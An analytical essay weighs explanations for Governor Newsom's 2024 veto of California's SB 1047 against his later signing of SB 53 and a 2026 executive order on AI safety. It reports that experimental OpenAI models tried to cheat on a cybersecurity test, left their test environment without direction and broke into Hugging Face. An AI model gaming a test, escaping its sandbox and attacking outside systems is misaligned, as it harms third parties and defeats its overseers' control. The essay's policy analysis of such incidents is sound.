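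Newsom's ambition could still explain the veto if few voters cared about the bill and many donors did. Ball suspected that Newsom had timed the announcement for a San Francisco 49ers game so that fewer people would notice. The timing is weak evidence for this, because the deadline for signing bills was already close.

Mowshowitz mentioned another political theory, that powerful people did not want Wiener to have a major success. Pelosi, who was close to Newsom, had denied that her opposition to the bill was for her daughter's sake. But Lofgren also lobbied against the bill and had no such family interest in its defeat.

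### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about what Newsom would do with the next AI safety bill. The table lists the two versions of the design explanation separately.

| Explanation | What Newsom would do next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about catastrophic risk | Sign bills on deepfakes and other present harms, but refuse even a mild law on catastrophe | He signs a catastrophe law without strong new evidence of danger |
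| Design: the bill left out small models | Ask for a law that covers dangerous models of any size | He signs a law limited to the largest models |
| Design: the bill ignored uses | Support rules for AI in settings such as hospitals and power grids | He signs a law that regulates models whatever their use |
| Concern for industry | Sign a law that leading AI companies can accept, with lighter duties | He signs a strict law despite their united opposition |
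| Political ambition | Avoid angering donors while voters pay little attention, then seek credit for AI safety if they start to care | He takes an unpopular position that donors also dislike |

Supporters and opponents of the bill both predicted what would come next. Ball expected California to remain the main venue for the national debate over AI policy for at least a year, and feared there would be rules for every industrial use of AI. Mowshowitz expected much the same and thought such rules would burden ordinary businesses without preventing catastrophe. Alexander wrote that Newsom "obviously has no plan" for a stricter law that also covered small models.

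The prediction about small models is the easiest to check, because any new law must specify which developers it covers. If Newsom signed another law restricted to the most expensive models, then his main stated objection was not decisive, unless new evidence had changed his mind. The prediction about ambition is the hardest to check, because almost any decision will please either donors or voters.

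If the next bill were as demanding as SB 1047, it would be difficult to tell whether Newsom was concerned for industry or doubted the risk, because both explanations predict another veto. A bill that cost companies less would separate them, since someone who thought catastrophe too speculative for legislation would still object, while someone worried about costs might sign. If resentment of Wiener had mattered, Newsom should also have been reluctant to sign a replacement by Wiener, such as SB 53, which Wiener sent him a year later.

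## What Newsom's later decisions show about the veto

Two of Newsom's later decisions help test the explanations for his veto: doubt about catastrophic risk, disagreement with the bill's design, concern for industry, and political ambition. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a lighter law on the same risks, also written by Wiener. On 18 September 2026, he issued an executive order that revived some of the ideas he had vetoed.

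### The working group and "trust, but verify"

In his veto message, Newsom called for regulation based on evidence about where AI was heading, and the same day he asked a group of experts to help provide that evidence. In a press release, the Governor of California (2024) referred to "potentially catastrophic risks" and promised to work with the Legislature on the matter in its next session.

The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They released a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on 17 June.

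Under their "trust, but verify" approach, companies would keep managing the risks of their own models but would have to disclose enough for others to check what they were doing. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the draft advised lawmakers to make companies disclose risks, have independent third parties evaluate models, protect whistleblowers, and consider a system for telling the government about harmful models. SB 1047 had contained some version of all four.

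The group endorsed no particular bill. But in a passage quoted in Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), it wrote that evidence of two risks had grown since the March draft: models helping novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control over the models themselves. Part of the evidence came from AI companies' own reports of "concerning capability jumps".

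Advisers Newsom had chosen, including one who had opposed SB 1047, warned him of the risk before he had to decide on SB 53. If he doubted the risk in 2024, he had some reason to doubt it less by September 2025.

### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. In July, after the group's final report, he expanded it beyond whistleblowers and CalCompute to require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. A California Legislature analysis lists three sponsors. Two of them, Economic Security California Action and Encode (formerly Encode Justice), had also sponsored SB 1047.

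The table compares the enrolled SB 1047 with the enacted SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and of some expensive fine-tuned models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
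| Size of catastrophe | Mass casualties or, for some harms, at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Published plans | Redacted safety and security protocol; the Attorney General can request the full text | Redacted "frontier AI framework", and a transparency report with each new model |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
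| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None; the framework must describe the company's use of outside assessors |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down the copies it controls | No such duty |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care; ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No new duty of care; existing law still applies |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, mostly only after harm or an imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
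| Whistleblowers | Employees who report violations or dangerous models | Employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report violations or a specific and substantial danger |

SB 53 is much lighter overall than SB 1047. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047, and it is $1 million under SB 53. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

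SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in a few places, though. The state can fine a large developer for failing to publish a framework or to follow it, even if the failure hurts nobody. The August amendments had removed most such fines from SB 1047. Under SB 53, a large developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, and it must not make materially false statements about how it manages that risk.

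The law also partly accommodates people who wanted federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least equivalent to California's, and developers can then follow that instead. This reduces the risk of duplicate reports, though it would not have satisfied anyone who wanted California not to regulate at all.

### The threshold that Newsom had criticised

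SB 53 keeps SB 1047's computing threshold of 10^26 operations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted in July 2025 that SB 53, like SB 1047, would apply only to large frontier developers. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it used cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate, but a year later he signed a law that did much the same.

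SB 53's threshold is a little wider than SB 1047's in that it has no $100 million cost floor, so it will cover more models as computing gets cheaper. At 40 cents per 10^18 operations, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations costs about $40 million, so SB 53 covers it but SB 1047 would not have. SB 53 also counts the computing power a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). It does not count the computing power a model uses while answering, which was part of Dean Ball's point about OpenAI's o1.

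SB 53 is narrower for small companies. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue spends $200 million on computing power to train a model above the threshold. SB 1047 would have imposed its full set of duties on the company. Under SB 53, the start-up has to publish basic information about the model, report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not need a safety framework. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the Attorney General could not use them against the start-up even if it broke these rules.

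The Legislature acknowledged the gap in SB 53's findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Newsom therefore signed a law that put off addressing a danger he had stressed in his veto message.

Newsom had also called adaptability critical. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold by regulation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the Legislature can enact them. SB 53 is therefore harder to adapt than the bill Newsom vetoed, except that no minimum training cost limits its coverage.

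SB 53 also gives a developer the same duties whether customers use its model to run power stations or to write birthday cards. This counts against the other version of the design explanation, that Newsom wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

A crude threshold arguably matters less when the duties are light, because a company that is covered unnecessarily loses little. That is a sensible defence of SB 53, but it implies that Newsom cared more about the burden on developers than about how the law selected them. He also can't easily blame a lack of time. In the signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Governor of California, 2025), Wiener thanked Newsom's administration for "working with us to refine the legislation", help he said he had not received in 2024. Newsom's staff therefore had an opportunity to raise the issue of small models if that had been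 his main concern.

This cooperation also makes it less likely that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 to deny Wiener a success, since he gave Wiener one a year later.

### Anthropic's endorsement and what the bill lost

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, as the Assembly privacy committee recorded in its analysis of the bill. It had never formally supported SB 1047.

SB 53 is closer than SB 1047 to what Anthropic had asked for. The Legislature had refused five of the company's demands in 2024, and SB 53 meets four of them. It allows 15 days to report most incidents, does not require cloud providers to check their customers, excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and has no catch-all clause for "other grave harms". It only partly meets the fifth demand, on whistleblowers. Its new protections cover fewer employees than SB 1047 would have, but those employees can still report a dangerous model when the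 company has followed its own plan.

SB 53's penalties also resemble the limited enforcement before harm occurs that Anthropic proposed in 2024. But the law leaves out the extra liability after a catastrophe that the company had offered in return.

Critics say Wiener traded away SB 1047's safety and liability provisions to get a law. Their best argument is that SB 53 makes companies describe their precautions but does not require the precautions to be good enough. A company could publish a weak framework, follow it exactly and comply with the law. SB 53 also replaces SB 1047's duty of reasonable care with only a statement of intent that safety "will depend in part on" developers taking "due care".

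The California Assembly privacy committee's version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the small industry of AI auditors time to grow. Negotiators removed that requirement before the bill became law. The enacted law therefore does rather little for the "verify" half of the working group's approach. On the day of the signing, the group's three leaders wrote only that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

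Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the approach more favourably, as a way to start with transparency and build the evidence needed for later regulation. This view has some merit, since published frameworks let outsiders compare companies, and a plaintiff in a negligence case could point out that a developer had broken its own rules. But the approach depends on the state learning about dangers before they become disasters, and SB 53's reporting rules soon failed to capture a serious warning.

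### What SB 53 suggests about the veto

SB 53 best supports the explanation that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 out of concern for industry. If that was his reason, he would be expected to sign a law with lighter duties that leading companies could accept. His statement at the signing also fits this explanation. He said California could protect communities while making sure that the AI industry "continues to thrive", and that SB 53 "strikes that balance". The cuts to audits, penalties and liability are better evidence than Anthropic's endorsement, which adds only a little because Anthropic was one company and had been fairly positive about SB 1047 too.

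It looks less likely that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he thought AI catastrophes were too speculative for any law. If he had thought so, he would have had little reason to sign a later law whose definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". SB 1047 had been controversial partly because of such scenarios.

Milder doubt about the risk could still explain both decisions. Newsom may have thought catastrophe likely enough to justify published plans and small fines, but not audits and a duty of care. Such doubt is hard to distinguish from concern for industry, because someone who thinks the risk is low will accept fewer costs to reduce it. The working group's warning may also have led Newsom to take the risk more seriously in 2025 than he had a year earlier, so his later decision may not show what he believed when he vetoed the bill.

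### The executive order of September 2026

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test left a test environment without human direction and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Wright (2026) in *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation*. The state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

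Under SB 53, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage will usually fall outside the law.

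Pho reported on 9 September that Wiener thought Newsom should have chosen the original bill. Wiener had a good argument on reporting, because SB 1047 did not require an injury for an incident to be reportable. An incident in which a model acted without a user's request could have qualified if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI might have disputed that the risk had increased, but it would have had to consider the question within 72 hours.

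It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's agents were being evaluated at the time, and an evaluation did not trigger the bill's duties to assess a model and put safeguards in place. The requirements for a safety protocol and a means of shutdown would already have applied, but a shutdown helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026) reports that in his executive order of 18 September, Newsom told the Government Operations Agency to speed up work on two laws he had signed the previous week. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The agency also had to bring together experts, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services, and deliver recommendations within two months.

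Newsom asked the experts to consider several further measures, none of which the order itself imposed on companies:

- an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", for frontier models, perhaps with an independent organisation checking that it works;
- independent organisations on site at frontier companies to carry out regular audits and evaluations;
- independent checks on the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file;
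- a wider definition of critical safety incidents that includes loss of control.

CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* also reported that the order did not yet require a shutoff. Some headlines prematurely described new safety rules.

Five days later Newsom named four experts in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026): Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The first working group had taken almost nine months to produce its final report, while this one had until 16 November.

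### The recommendations and the lawsuit

The results came out on 18 November and went well beyond SB 1047. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state should set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies. Companies would need independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

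Under SB 1047, only a court could have ordered a shutdown. The idea that the state should write binding standards is closer to the bill's February 2024 version, which would have made the Frontier Model Division's guidance binding.

The proposed standards would apply to "all AI developers". This is the first real support in Newsom's later record for the objection that SB 1047 covered too few models, but it came more than two years after the veto, and after he had signed one law that kept the threshold.

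The recommendations are not yet law, and Newsom may never have to sign them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January 2027 and has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom therefore gets credit for proposing strict rules, but Becerra will probably have to negotiate them with the companies.

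California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own framework or hiding an incident, but it does not require adequate safeguards, so the state's claim has to rest on other law. The lawsuit shows that the state can act after harm without SB 1047, but under that bill the Attorney General could also have argued that OpenAI failed to take the care it required, and sought a penalty if a violation had caused harm.

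The lawsuit is weak evidence of Newsom's own views, because the Attorney General normally brings such cases for the state and is elected separately from the governor.

### Why a change of mind does not settle what he believed in 2024

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, called the order a "change of tune" in response to growing public alarm. The order is weak evidence that Newsom had not believed in the danger when he vetoed SB 1047 and that the break-in persuaded him, because other explanations fit it almost as well.

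If the break-in was enough to persuade someone who doubted catastrophic risk, Newsom's order is weak evidence of what he believed in 2024. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone thought in 2024 that he was equally likely to doubt the risk or to take it seriously but dislike the bill. If a governor who had always taken the risk seriously had a 90% chance of issuing such an order after the break-in, and a former doubter had an 80% chance, the order would raise the probability that Newsom had taken the risk seriously all along from 50% to only about 53%.

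Political conditions had also changed. Kuang reported that several industry leaders had endorsed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in AI development. A governor who cared mainly about the industry's wishes would have found it much easier to propose strict rules in September 2026 than in September 2024. Voters were also more worried about AI, and Kuang described Newsom as a likely presidential contender in 2028. Political ambition would therefore explain the order at least as well as a sincere change of mind.

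Ambition explains the timing particularly well, since an ambitious governor would be expected to seek credit for AI safety once the public started to care. But a governor who was sincerely alarmed by the break-in would have acted at about the same time. He would also have had good reason to announce his recommendations in Washington, as Newsom did, because he would want Congress to adopt them.

Critics have also accused Newsom of dropping the evidence standard he set in the veto message. R Street's *California's AI contradiction* argues that an earlier AI order, from March 2026, imposed stringent standards without the analytical foundation he had demanded in 2024. The September order is easier to defend on this point, because Newsom issued it after an incident and asked experts for advice before any new requirements took effect. It may be consistent with the veto message, since he had wanted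 better evidence and by then had some.

SB 53 is a better guide to the veto than the order is, because Newsom signed it ten months before the break-in, when the industry had not yet called for a slowdown and the public was less alarmed. With SB 53, he also had to accept or reject specific wording, including the threshold he had criticised. In the order, he could ask experts to study a kill switch without deciding which models should have one or who would pay for it.
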